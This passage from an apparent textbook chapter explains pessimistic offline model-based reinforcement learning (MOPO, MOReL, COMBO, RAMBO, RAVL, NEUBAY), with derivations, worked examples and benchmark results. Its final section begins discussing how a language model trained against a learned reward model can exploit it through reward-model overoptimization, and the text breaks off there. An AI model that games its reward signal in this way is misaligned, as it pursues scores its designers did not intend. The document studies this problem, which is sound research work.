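Under certain conditions, a policy's penalized return can't exceed its true return. To see why, imagine a rollout that follows the world model for its first $j$ steps and the real environment from then on. Switching one step later changes a single transition. The return therefore changes only by the difference in value between the next state that the model predicts and the one that would really follow. Adding up these changes gives the whole gap between predicted and true return:

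$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, G(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $G(s,a)$ is the expected true value of the model's next state minus that of the real next state, and the expectation covers rollouts of the policy in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and the effective horizon $h$, so $G$ is at most $h$ times the total variation distance between the two predictions. Now suppose $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as that distance for every state and action. With $\lambda = \gamma h$, the penalty covers any possible overestimate, and the penalized return $\tilde J$ satisfies

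$$\tilde J(\pi) \le J(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Yu and colleagues also limit how much the agent can lose through its caution. If $U(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of $u$ over a policy's rollouts, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \left[\, J(\pi) - 2\lambda\, U(\pi) \,\right]$$

The factor of 2 appears because the model may already underrate a good policy by $\lambda U(\pi)$, and the algorithm then subtracts the same amount again. The networks trained on transitions from the policy that collected the data, so that policy should have a small $U$, and the new policy should do at least about as well as it did.

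In the example of the three plans, this guarantee requires more caution than the agent needs to choose well. The model overestimates the bad plan's return by 100, and the plan's total uncertainty is 30, so the plan's score falls to its true return only when $\lambda$ reaches about 3.3. By then the agent already prefers the familiar plan. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent chooses the best plan, even though the bad plan's score is 90 and its true return is only 20.

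Nobody knows how to compute a $u$ that meets the condition for a neural network. As in PETS, each network predicts a variance for the next state, and MOPO uses the largest predicted standard deviation as $u$. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, so they tuned $\lambda$. On the standard benchmark, they mostly tried values of 1 and 5 and kept whichever gave the best final performance in the real simulator, a comparison that someone with only recorded data couldn't make.

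They also tested tasks that the recordings did not contain. In one, the data came from Half-Cheetah, the two-legged runner, as it learned to run, but the new reward was for jumping. In another, a four-legged ant had learned to run straight ahead, and the new reward was for running at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns with different penalties.

| Penalty | Half-Cheetah, running | Half-Cheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
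|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |
| Disagreement within the ensemble | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | 3,819 | – |

On the running task, where the data included plenty of running, neither practical penalty made a difference. On the new tasks, the policy failed without a penalty. With MOPO's penalty, it more than doubled the best recorded score on jumping (1,809) and somewhat exceeded the best recorded score on the angled run (2,312). But when the required angle rose to 60 degrees, the average return was 841, less than half that of the best recorded attempt, and at 90 degrees it was negative.

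A simulation of HIV treatment, in which the agent sets the doses of two drugs, is closer to the medical cases that motivate offline learning. MOPO scored 13,485 on it, while BEAR, a model-free method that keeps its actions close to those in the data, scored 11,709. An agent that could experiment on the simulated patients scored 25,716.

### Ending the rollout where the models disagree

Kidambi and colleagues use a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. Their method, MOReL, trains an ensemble of four networks. For each state and action, it measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

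$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \left\| f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \right\|$$

If this disagreement is below a threshold, MOReL treats the situation as known and uses the world model's prediction. Otherwise, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. Any planning algorithm can then search this altered model.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 1$, entering HALT gives a return of −100 from that point on. A plan that earns a reward of 1 at each of 20 steps, but takes an unknown action on the last, scores about −64. The agent therefore prefers a plan that earns nothing but stays in known situations, which scores 0. This makes MOReL nearly the opposite of R-Max.

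Suppose the good unfamiliar plan's total uncertainty of 12 comes from four steps with an uncertainty of 3 each. MOPO with $\lambda = 1$ subtracts 12 and still chooses the plan. MOReL with a threshold of 2 ends the rollout at the first of those steps. Yu, Thomas and colleagues see an advantage in the gradual penalty here, because the policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. The advantage of a cut-off is that rewards the model predicts after an unknown step never count, however large they are.

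The guarantee for MOReL resembles MOPO's. Apart from errors about where the agent starts, a policy's return in the altered model can exceed its true return only because of the remaining errors in known situations. The method loses most when the best policy soon has to pass through something unknown. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the best policy first does so after $T$ steps, this part of the possible loss is

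$$2h\,\gamma^{T}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 181 for an unknown situation reached after 10 steps and 1.3 for one reached after 500 steps, out of a possible range of 200. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no offline algorithm can do much better.

In their experiments, the return in the altered model closely followed the return in the real simulator and never exceeded it by much. Learning was also steadier than without the safeguard. However, these results may not be due to the HALT rule itself. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the original paper with its released code and found that the code has no absorbing HALT state, uses a noticeably different penalty, and sets a minimum rollout length of four steps that the original paper does not mention.

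### Lowering values without measuring uncertainty

MOPO and MOReL both need to know where the model is unreliable. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, avoid estimating this. Their method trains a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It lowers $Q$ for situations that are common in the model's rollouts and raises it for those that are common in the recorded data. For a problem small enough to store every value in a table, the update is

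$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; \underbrace{r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]}_{\text{ordinary estimate}} \;-\; \beta\, \frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{f\, d(s,a) + (1-f)\,\rho(s,a)}$$

Here $\rho$ is how often the current policy's rollouts contain the situation, $d$ is how often the data contain it, and $f$ is the share of training transitions that are recorded. The setting $\beta$ controls the strength of the correction.

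With $f = 0.5$, if a hard push makes up 1 percent of the rollouts and never occurs in the data, its value falls by $2\beta$. If a gentle push makes up 1 percent of the data but only 0.2 percent of the rollouts, its value rises by $1.33\beta$. A push that is equally common in both keeps its ordinary estimate. As the policy moves away from the data, its rollouts contain more situations that the data lacks. The values of these situations fall, which makes training less likely to move the policy further toward them.

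Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that for a large enough $\beta$, the estimated return of a policy from the starting states is no higher than its true return. But when values are stored in a table, the update subtracts the same $2\beta$ from every situation missing from the data, however well the model predicts it. Equal deductions would leave the bad unfamiliar plan ahead of the good one until $\beta$ was large enough for the familiar plan to beat both. A neural network can reduce this problem because it carries over some value from recorded situations to similar new ones.

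COMBO still outperformed MOPO and MOReL on tasks that required new behaviour. In one, the recordings came from a robot arm that had learned to open a door, and the new task was to close it. COMBO succeeded in 98 percent of attempts, MOPO in 66 percent and MOReL in 43 percent. On the jumping task, COMBO scored 5,309 and MOPO scored 4,017.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues suggest that poor uncertainty estimates explain much of the gap. They found that MOPO's estimate predicted the model's actual error badly on the jumping and angled-running tasks. But when Yu, Thomas and colleagues used the true error as MOPO's penalty on the jumping task, it scored 3,819, slightly lower than with the estimate. So better uncertainty estimates alone would probably not have closed the gap on that task. Training the value function differently may have mattered more.

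COMBO also has a rule for choosing $\beta$ and $f$ without real trials. It tries a few settings and keeps the one that gives the lowest $Q$ on model-generated situations relative to recorded ones. This guards against overestimates, but a low value alone does not show that the resulting policy is good.

### Training the model against the policy

In *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022), the world model itself becomes pessimistic. The method looks for the policy with the best return in the worst model that still fits the data:

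$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\hat T \in \mathcal{M}_D} \; J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

The set $\mathcal{M}_D$ contains every model whose predictions on the recorded states and actions are close to those of the best-fitting model. Nothing restricts these models elsewhere, so the worst of them can predict very bad outcomes wherever data are missing. If the set contains the true environment, a policy's worst-case return over the set can't be higher than its true return.

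Finding the worst model exactly is impractical, so the algorithm, RAMBO, alternates between two kinds of training:

1. It first fits an ensemble of networks to the data in the ordinary way.
2. It generates rollouts of two or five steps from recorded states.
3. It updates the policy on recorded and predicted transitions to raise its return.
4. It updates the model to lower the policy's return while still predicting the recorded transitions, then goes back to step 2.

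In step 4, the model minimizes

$$\lambda\, J_{\hat T}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\ln \hat T(s', r \mid s, a)\right]$$

The first term makes a next state less likely if it is better than average under the policy, and more likely if it is worse. The second term counteracts this only for transitions in the data.

For example, suppose a push leaves the cube on its spot 70 percent of the time, for a return of 10, and otherwise knocks it off the table, for a return of 0. Suppose also that the policy always makes this push and that $\lambda$ is 0.0003, the nonzero value in Rigter and colleagues' experiments. In a simplified one-step version of the loss, the model's prediction depends on how common the push is in the data. If the push makes up 1 percent of the recordings, the model predicts success 63 percent of the time. At 0.01 percent, the prediction falls to 2 percent, and if the push is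 absent, the model predicts that it always fails.

RAMBO starts with an ordinary model and adds pessimism gradually, which Rigter and colleagues suggest helps the policy avoid getting stuck. In a small test problem where the data covered several separate ranges of actions, COMBO's corrections created false peaks in the value function, and the policy sometimes settled on one. RAMBO's policy did so less often, and RAMBO averaged 1.49, compared with 1.41 for COMBO.

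Subtracting a penalty and training an adversarial model are closely related. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) connects them through an adversary that can change the model's predictions but is penalized for each departure from them. Suppose five equally trusted models predict returns of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, with a mean of 8. The adversary chooses new weights for the models to minimize the expected return plus 10 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original weights. It raises the weight of the pessimistic model from 20 to about 40 percent, and the resulting score, including the divergence term, is 7.0. Subtracting one twentieth of the variance from the mean gives 7.2, almost the same score, without an adversary.

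### What the data have to cover

Theorists who study pessimism ask which policies an offline agent can match. Suppose the records contain 1,000 trials of one push, which succeeded 70 percent of the time, and a single trial of each of 50 other pushes, which all really succeed half the time. About 25 of those 50 pushes will have a perfect record because their only trial succeeded. An agent that picks the push with the highest average success rate will choose one of them.

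A pessimistic agent subtracts a margin that shrinks with the number of trials $n$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(51/0.05)}{2n}}$$

This margin has a 95 percent probability of covering the overestimates for all 51 pushes at once. It lowers the common push's score from 0.70 to 0.64 and a lucky push's score from 1 to −0.86, so the agent chooses the common push.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the first agent's mistake a spurious correlation, because chance makes an option look good when it has nothing to do with the best policy. Suppose the penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$ is always at least as large as the error in the estimate it corrects. Every corrected estimate is then too low by somewhere between 0 and $2\Gamma$. Since no estimate is too high, the agent can't choose a policy because of an overestimate. It can lose only by underrating the best policy $\pi^*$,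 so its loss is at most

$$2\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t} \Gamma(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The sum covers only the path of the best policy, so gaps in the data elsewhere don't add to the limit. Earlier theory generally had to assume that the data covered every policy the agent might consider, an assumption that Jin and colleagues note is often false in practice.

The pessimistic agent would still lose reward in a different way if one of the 50 rarely tried pushes really succeeded every time, because it would pass that push over. Jin and colleagues call this source of loss intrinsic uncertainty and prove that no offline method can eliminate it. They also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, their algorithm comes close to the best guarantee any method could achieve.

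Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, extended the idea to the worst-case formulation that RAMBO later approximated. As Rigter and colleagues summarize the result, the solution is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover, whether or not that policy is optimal. Coverage enters through a number $C$, which is at most

$$\max_{s,a} \frac{\text{share of the comparison policy's time spent on } (s,a)}{\text{share of the data on } (s,a)}$$

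The possible loss grows with $\sqrt{C}$. For example, if a policy spends 10 percent of its time lifting the cube and only 0.1 percent of the data show lifting, the ratio of the two percentages is 100, and the limit on the loss can be ten times as high as with perfect coverage. If the data show no lifting, the ratio is infinite. $C$ may still be finite, because it measures how much larger the possible model errors are along the policy's path than on the data, and some models generalize well.

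The theorem requires the true environment to be among the models the learner considers. The straight-line model of the cube fails this condition. If all the straight lines through the origin that fit the data slope upwards, they all wrongly predict that full force is best, so pessimism over them would not help.

The choice of data also affected returns in experiments. Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on two data sets of equal size, one from a partly trained policy and one from random actions. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the return was 3,642 with the partly trained policy's data and 2,354 with the random data. On the four-legged Ant, the returns were 3,663 and 1,001.

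A pessimistic agent doesn't need a world model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, that subtracts a margin for uncertainty in every update. It adds that such model-free methods generally use the data less efficiently than model-based ones.

### Early results on D4RL

Researchers usually compare offline methods on D4RL, a public collection of recorded data (Fu, 2020). Earlier benchmarks had relied on partly trained agents, so D4RL includes recordings of human demonstrators, hand-written controllers and mixtures of policies. But model-based papers most often report results on data from three simulated robots controlled by random, partly trained or fully trained agents. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert.

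Rigter and colleagues published a comparison of all four methods in 2022. The table averages their scores over the three robots. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data include everything that policy did while learning, and "medium-expert" data combine medium data with expert behaviour. CQL is the model-free method on which COMBO is based, and imitation means copying the recorded actions.

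| Data | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO | RAMBO | CQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 38.8 | 21.2 | 24.4 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 39.1 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 85.8 | 66.5 | 23.9 |
| Medium-replay | 58.9 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 83.5 | 77.4 | 20.5 |
| Medium-expert | 25.2 | 85.9 | 99.1 | 81.8 | 102.3 | 51.4 |
| Average | 34.5 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 68.9 | 64.0 | 25.1 |

MOReL, COMBO and CQL have almost the same average score, so a world model gave no clear overall advantage on these tasks. It helped most with random data, where copying the recorded behaviour is useless and the agent has to combine pieces of poor behaviour into something better. With medium-expert data, CQL did best.

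RAMBO's lead is also partly due to tuning. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each data set and reported the one with the best real performance. When they chose the setting by a rule that used only offline information, the average fell from 68.9 to 65.5. Without any adversarial training, the average was 57.9, though that version did best on some data sets.

Despite its low average, MOPO improved on MBPO, the method to which it adds a penalty. In the original 2020 experiments, on the same kinds of data, MOPO averaged 36.7 and plain MBPO averaged 23.5. The penalty did not help everywhere, since MOPO scored only 24 on Hopper's medium-expert data and MBPO scored 56.

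All four methods did poorly on AntMaze, another part of D4RL, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. Over six data sets, MOPO and MOReL averaged 0, RAMBO 11 and COMBO 23. Imitation averaged 20, and IQL, a model-free method, averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues mention the possibility that policies trained in a model are too aggressive and run into walls. If so, these forms of pessimism failed to discourage aggressive plans that the model overrated.

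### Pessimism in recent methods

MOPO and MOReL, two of the original designs, remain in use, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents them as the main examples of offline learning with a model. The book describes methods like MOPO as typically estimating epistemic uncertainty from ensemble disagreement, whereas MOPO's original estimate also included randomness in the environment.

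Ensembles of larger world models require more computation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that predicts whole trajectories with a diffusion model. Training several diffusion models would take too much computation, and a diffusion model doesn't output the variance that MOPO uses. The method therefore subtracts an uncertainty measure similar to MOReL's instead from the reward at each predicted step.

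*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in unreliable regions, as MOReL does, but gives a reward of 0 afterwards rather than a large negative one. This discourages the agent from entering those regions only if it would otherwise expect positive rewards. In a task where the reward is minus the cube's distance from its spot, every ordinary step has a negative reward, so ending the rollout early would raise the total. A designer would have to shift the rewards or add a penalty.

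For robots, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO, a policy-training algorithm that limits the size of each update. The world model is trained on the recorded data to predict several steps ahead. The penalty lowers the reward for imagined transitions with high epistemic uncertainty, so the policy can move somewhat beyond the recorded behaviour but is discouraged from relying on uncertain predictions.

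## Disputes over why pessimism works and whether it is needed

MOPO, MOReL and their successors penalize uncertainty because a policy trained in a learned model might otherwise exploit the model's errors. If that is the only reason the penalty helps, a model without errors should not need one. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself.

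### Failure with a perfect model

They kept the rest of the standard procedure, so rollouts still began at recorded states and stopped after a few steps. The penalty was now zero because a perfect model has no uncertainty to penalize. Without their penalties, methods of this type are all the same algorithm, so one set of runs tests them all.

As a baseline, Sims and colleagues used the scores that MOBILE, a strong penalty-based method from 2023, achieved with a learned model. Averaged over three data sets per robot, the score fell from 108 with the learned model to 32 with the perfect model on Hopper, and from 98 to 8 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. On Half-Cheetah it fell only from 85 to 76.

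### Values that training never corrects

Their explanation concerns the value function. A five-step rollout leaves out all later rewards, so the algorithm relies on $Q(s,a)$ to account for them. For every imagined transition from $s$ to $s'$, it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

This changes the value at $s$ and takes the value at $s'$ as given. With short rollouts, errors then build up as follows:

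1. Some states lie so far from the recorded ones that no policy can reach them before the last step of a rollout. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states.
2. The rollout ends there, so such a state only ever appears as $s'$. Other updates use its value, but none corrects it.
3. The network's guesses for these states are arbitrary, and some are far too high. Training favours actions with high values, so the policy starts to head for the overrated states.
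4. Each overestimate raises the value of the state before it, and then of the one before that. If the last state of a $k$-step rollout has an error of $\epsilon$, it adds $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the error at step $t$.

Suppose the cube stays within 10 centimetres of the table's centre in all the recordings, and one push moves it at most 4 centimetres. A five-step rollout can bring it to the ring between 26 and 30 centimetres from the centre, but only on the last step. If the network's estimate for that ring is 50 and the true value is 10, the error of 40 adds about 38 to the estimated value at the start of the rollout. Because the same network estimates the value of every state, raising its estimates for nearby states also tends to raise its estimate for the ring, which increases the error again.

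On one Walker2d data set, Sims and colleagues trained a policy in a learned model without a penalty, and the estimated values grew past 10 billion. With $\gamma = 0.99$, values that large would require predicted rewards of about 100 million per step. The model predicted an average of 3.96, the same as the simulator gave, so false rewards can't explain the growth.

A smaller experiment isolates the cause. The agent moved a point around a plane, again with perfect dynamics, using 10-step rollouts for a 30-step task. It improved at first, then ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary spot at the edge of its reach. The agent learned the task when the researchers corrected the values at edge-of-reach states alone, which were 0.4 percent of the states over training.

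### Pessimism about values

Their remedy, called RAVL, usually trains ten value networks and builds each update from the lowest of their estimates:

$$Q_n(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \min_{i} Q_i(s', \pi(s'))$$

If the ten networks' estimates of the ring's value range from 5 to 50, the update uses 5. In states that come up often in training, the estimates are usually close together, so taking the minimum lowers the value only slightly. Another term in the loss keeps the networks from becoming too similar.

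With the perfect model, RAVL averaged 96 over the nine data sets, compared with 39 for the standard procedure. With a learned model and no penalty on model uncertainty, it averaged 94, close to MOBILE's 97. RAVL is still a pessimistic method, but it applies pessimism to the value function's estimates, not to the model's predictions.

Sims and colleagues think the older penalties worked largely by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. On three data sets, they found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks. These correlations are modest, so the penalties may well have other effects too.

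The model-error account still holds where models are poor or where the method has no learned value function. Sims and colleagues call model error a separate problem, and say edge-of-reach effects dominate on D4RL because the models there are accurate over short rollouts. On tasks with camera images, they found that RAVL worked better when they added an uncertainty penalty. The planners that Tian and colleagues studied scored a plan only by its predicted final state, and Ha and Schmidhuber's controller trained on whole imagined games. Neither used a value function, so edge-of-reach states can't explain their failures. The edge-of-reach explanation applies mainly to methods descended from MBPO, which combine short rollouts with learned values.

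### What the penalties measure

Even when model error is the problem, a penalty helps only if it is large when the error is large. Lu, Ball and colleagues checked this in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies in learned models without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They then ran the state and action from each imagined step in the simulator and compared the real next state with the predicted one.

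The measures differ in what they count as uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict that a push will move the cube 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 centimetres, each with a predicted standard deviation of 1. MOPO takes the largest predicted standard deviation, which is 1, and would get the same figure if all five networks predicted 10. MOReL takes the largest gap between two predictions, which is 4. A standard measure from statistics, the ensemble standard deviation, combines both sources:

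$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \;+\; \mathrm{Var}(\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N)} \;=\; \sqrt{1 + 2} \;\approx\; 1.7$$

The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true error. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the predictions in exactly the order of their errors, and 0 means no relation. "Other recordings" are data sets that different policies collected on the same robot.

| Measure | Half-Cheetah, other recordings | Half-Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
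|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL's | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The first three measures track error, but on Half-Cheetah they track it less well for policies that exploit the model, which is when an agent most needs them. Training a policy against a penalty could make this worse, but the experiment did not test this.

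Lu and colleagues also found that the measures detect model error better than they detect unfamiliarity. The ensemble standard deviation ranked a step whose error was in the top 10 percent above an ordinary step about 90 percent of the time. For steps unusually far from the recorded data, it did so 79 percent of the time. This may be an advantage, because the agent has no reason to avoid an unfamiliar push that the model predicts correctly. Lu and colleagues suggest that such cases may explain much of the success of model-based methods.

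### How much depends on tuning

Lu and colleagues then tuned a MOPO-like method with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose each new trial. They searched over the type and weight of the penalty, the length of the rollouts and the number of networks. On 12 D4RL data sets, the average score rose from 34.2 to 65.2. That is about level with MOReL and COMBO, although MOReL's published scores came from a more favourable version of the data. MOPO's poor showing against those methods may therefore be due more to its settings than to its form of pessimism.

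Some of the best settings were far outside the usual range. For Hopper's medium-expert data, the search selected 43-step rollouts and a penalty weight of 39, where the original MOPO experiments had tried only 1 and 5 for each. The score rose from 25 to 106. Lu and colleagues observed that the model's errors came in spikes rather than growing steadily, and that a rollout could return to realistic states after a spike. A long rollout can therefore be useful if the penalty is heavy at the spikes. Work by Sims and colleagues suggests that longer rollouts may also help because they leave fewer states that the policy can reach only at the end of a rollout.

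An offline agent could not run this search, so Lu and colleagues also tested one fixed configuration on every data set. It used 20-step rollouts, the ensemble standard deviation and a rule that adjusts the penalty's weight during training. This configuration scored 49.0, so about half of the improvement did not depend on tuning for each task.

Tuning also had limits. On a task in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen, the best settings raised the score on expert data from 15 to 51, but the model-free method CQL scored 107. Lu and colleagues suspect that the world model did not capture the task's infrequent rewards.

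### Planning for the average case

A better penalty would not answer the objection that pessimism pursues the wrong goal. A worst-case method such as RAMBO scores a policy by its return in the least favourable model that fits the data. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, score it by its average return over all plausible models:

$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[\, J_M(\pi) \,\right]$$

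Here $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability of model $M$ given the data $D$ and some prior beliefs. Schneider's planner and PILCO also averaged over possible models. Ghosh and colleagues add that the best policy for this objective generally needs memory, because the agent can use what happens during an episode to tell which models are wrong.

They give the example of a driver whose data mostly cover main roads. A side street might be quicker, but few recorded trips used it. Suppose it is equally likely to be clear or blocked, with these travel times in minutes:

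| Policy | Clear | Blocked | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the main road | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Take the side street and stay on it | 15 | 90 | 52.5 | 90 |
| Take the side street, turn back if blocked | 15 | 40 | 27.5 | 40 |

A worst-case planner takes the main road, and so does a planner that uses the average but can't change course on the way. Only a planner that uses the average and can turn back takes the side street.

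The result also depends on the probabilities. If the chance of a clear street is below 40 percent, the main road has the better average. As with Smith and Winkler's correction, a bad prior can lead to a bad choice.

To adapt, the agent multiplies the weight of each model by the probability that the model gave to what just happened:

$$w(M) \;\propto\; p_M(r, s' \mid s, a)\; w(M)$$

If a queue of cars is nine times as likely on a blocked street as on a clear one, seeing a queue raises the probability that the street is blocked from 50 to 90 percent. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an optimal policy needs only the current state and these probabilities.

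In another of their examples, pessimism fails completely. The agent has to leave a room with four doors, and an image shows which one is unlocked. If the agent misreads the image, a fixed policy keeps trying the same locked door for the rest of the episode, however heavily uncertainty is penalized. An adaptive policy tries another door after the first one fails to open.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

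Ghosh and colleagues thought modeling every plausible environment was impractical, so their algorithm uses an ensemble of value functions, which it still trains pessimistically. Ni, Derman and colleagues dropped explicit pessimism in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains a policy with memory on an ensemble of world models and subtracts no penalty.

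In the first example, an agent has 100 tries at choosing between two options, and its records cover only option A, which pays 1 in 50 percent of tries. With a large enough pessimism penalty, the agent never tries option B. Without one, it learns to sample B briefly and keep whichever option pays more. Suppose it samples B ten times. If B pays 1 in only 10 percent of tries, the agent earns about 46, compared with the 50 it would expect from always choosing A. If B pays 1 in 90 percent of tries, it earns about 90.

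In robot tasks, removing the penalty brings back the edge-of-reach problem. RAVL deals with it by lowering the value at the end of a rollout, whereas NEUBAY makes the rollout longer so that this value counts for less. After $H$ steps, the estimate of the return is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1} \;+\; \gamma^H Q(\hat h_{t+H}, \hat a_{t+H})$$

where $\hat h$ is everything the agent has seen so far, including the imagined steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error in the last term keeps 95 percent of its size after 5 steps, 53 percent after 64 and less than 1 percent after 512.

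Long rollouts give the model more chances to go wrong, so NEUBAY stops a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data. MOReL also stops where its models disagree, but it then applies a large penalty, whereas NEUBAY uses the value function's estimate of future reward. NEUBAY also normalizes the signals inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step.

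Each rollout uses one of 100 networks throughout, because the real dynamics don't change during an episode either. Kurutach and colleagues had found that this arrangement let policies exploit individual models, and a policy with memory might even learn to recognize a model by its mistakes. The large ensemble may make that harder. Using 5 networks instead of 100 lowered the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks from 80 to 66.

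Ni and colleagues then changed one part of NEUBAY at a time. The table gives average scores on the same D4RL tasks and on NeoRL, a benchmark with the same robots but less varied data.

| Version | D4RL | NeoRL |
|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| Stops at the 99th percentile of recorded disagreement | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| Stops at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| Small penalty (weight 0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 |
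| Large penalty (weight 5) | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 |

Stopping rollouts earlier did the most damage, and the estimated values became much too high, as Sims and colleagues' account predicts. Janner and colleagues had found very long rollouts harmful, but their rollouts had a fixed length and continued even where the model was unreliable.

Memory made little difference on these tasks, so the results are stronger evidence for long rollouts than for adaptation. Memory mattered far more in AntMaze, where removing it lowered the average score from 43 to 1 on the four data sets on which NEUBAY scored at all.

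NEUBAY also still uses uncertainty, because disagreement determines how far it relies on the model. Adding a penalty helped on some data sets, and on Hopper's medium data it raised the score from 54 to 106. The best penalty weight varied between data sets, so using one reintroduces the tuning problem that Lu and colleagues described.

### Conditions that favour each approach

Across 33 data sets, NEUBAY had the best average score on 7, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant. Ni and colleagues sorted the data sets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how much of the task it covered:

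| Recorded data | Data sets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Pessimism is a safer choice when the recordings show good behaviour in a narrow range of situations. The agent then has little to gain from experimenting, and the ensemble may not include a model close to the truth. When the recorded behaviour is poor, staying near it guarantees a poor result, so trying something else is less risky. These comparisons somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform, because Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per data set in the real simulator, and the competing methods had similar help.

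Rollout length and penalty should also suit each other. Short rollouts need some protection against overestimating the value of their final states, even if the model is perfect, and RAVL provides it. Ni and colleagues describe another 2026 method, ADM-v2, that runs rollouts for the full 1,000 steps of an episode and does use a penalty. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could reduce performance when the penalty was light.

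Adaptation is useful only if the agent can notice a mistake, survive it and have time left to benefit. The driver can turn back from a blocked street, but an operator who has exceeded a reactor's pressure limit can't undo it. If the agent had 10 tries instead of 100 and used them all on option B, it would have none left to apply what it had learned. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest putting the penalty back.

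The position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if a policy will keep improving through interaction after training, offline learning should produce a starting point that adapts well, even if another policy would perform better when first deployed. That argument has little force for a controller that has to work unchanged from the start.

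## What the finding implies for optimizers that follow a learned score

Penalties, ensembles and shorter rollouts all change the score that a planner maximizes, but the planner still searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, whether or not the designer would want it. The same is true of any optimizer that follows a learned score, including systems with no world model. This is trivially true of a search that always finds the maximum. Its practical importance depends on how easily ordinary training finds behaviour that scores higher than it should, and on how bad that behaviour is.

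### Training a language model against a reward model

The most detailed measurements come from language models. To train one on human preferences, a developer collects pairs of responses, asks people which in each pair is better, and trains a second network to predict their choices. This network, called a reward model, can score any response. The developer optimizes the language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model is the policy here, and no part of the system predicts future states.

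Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when this optimization goes too far. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

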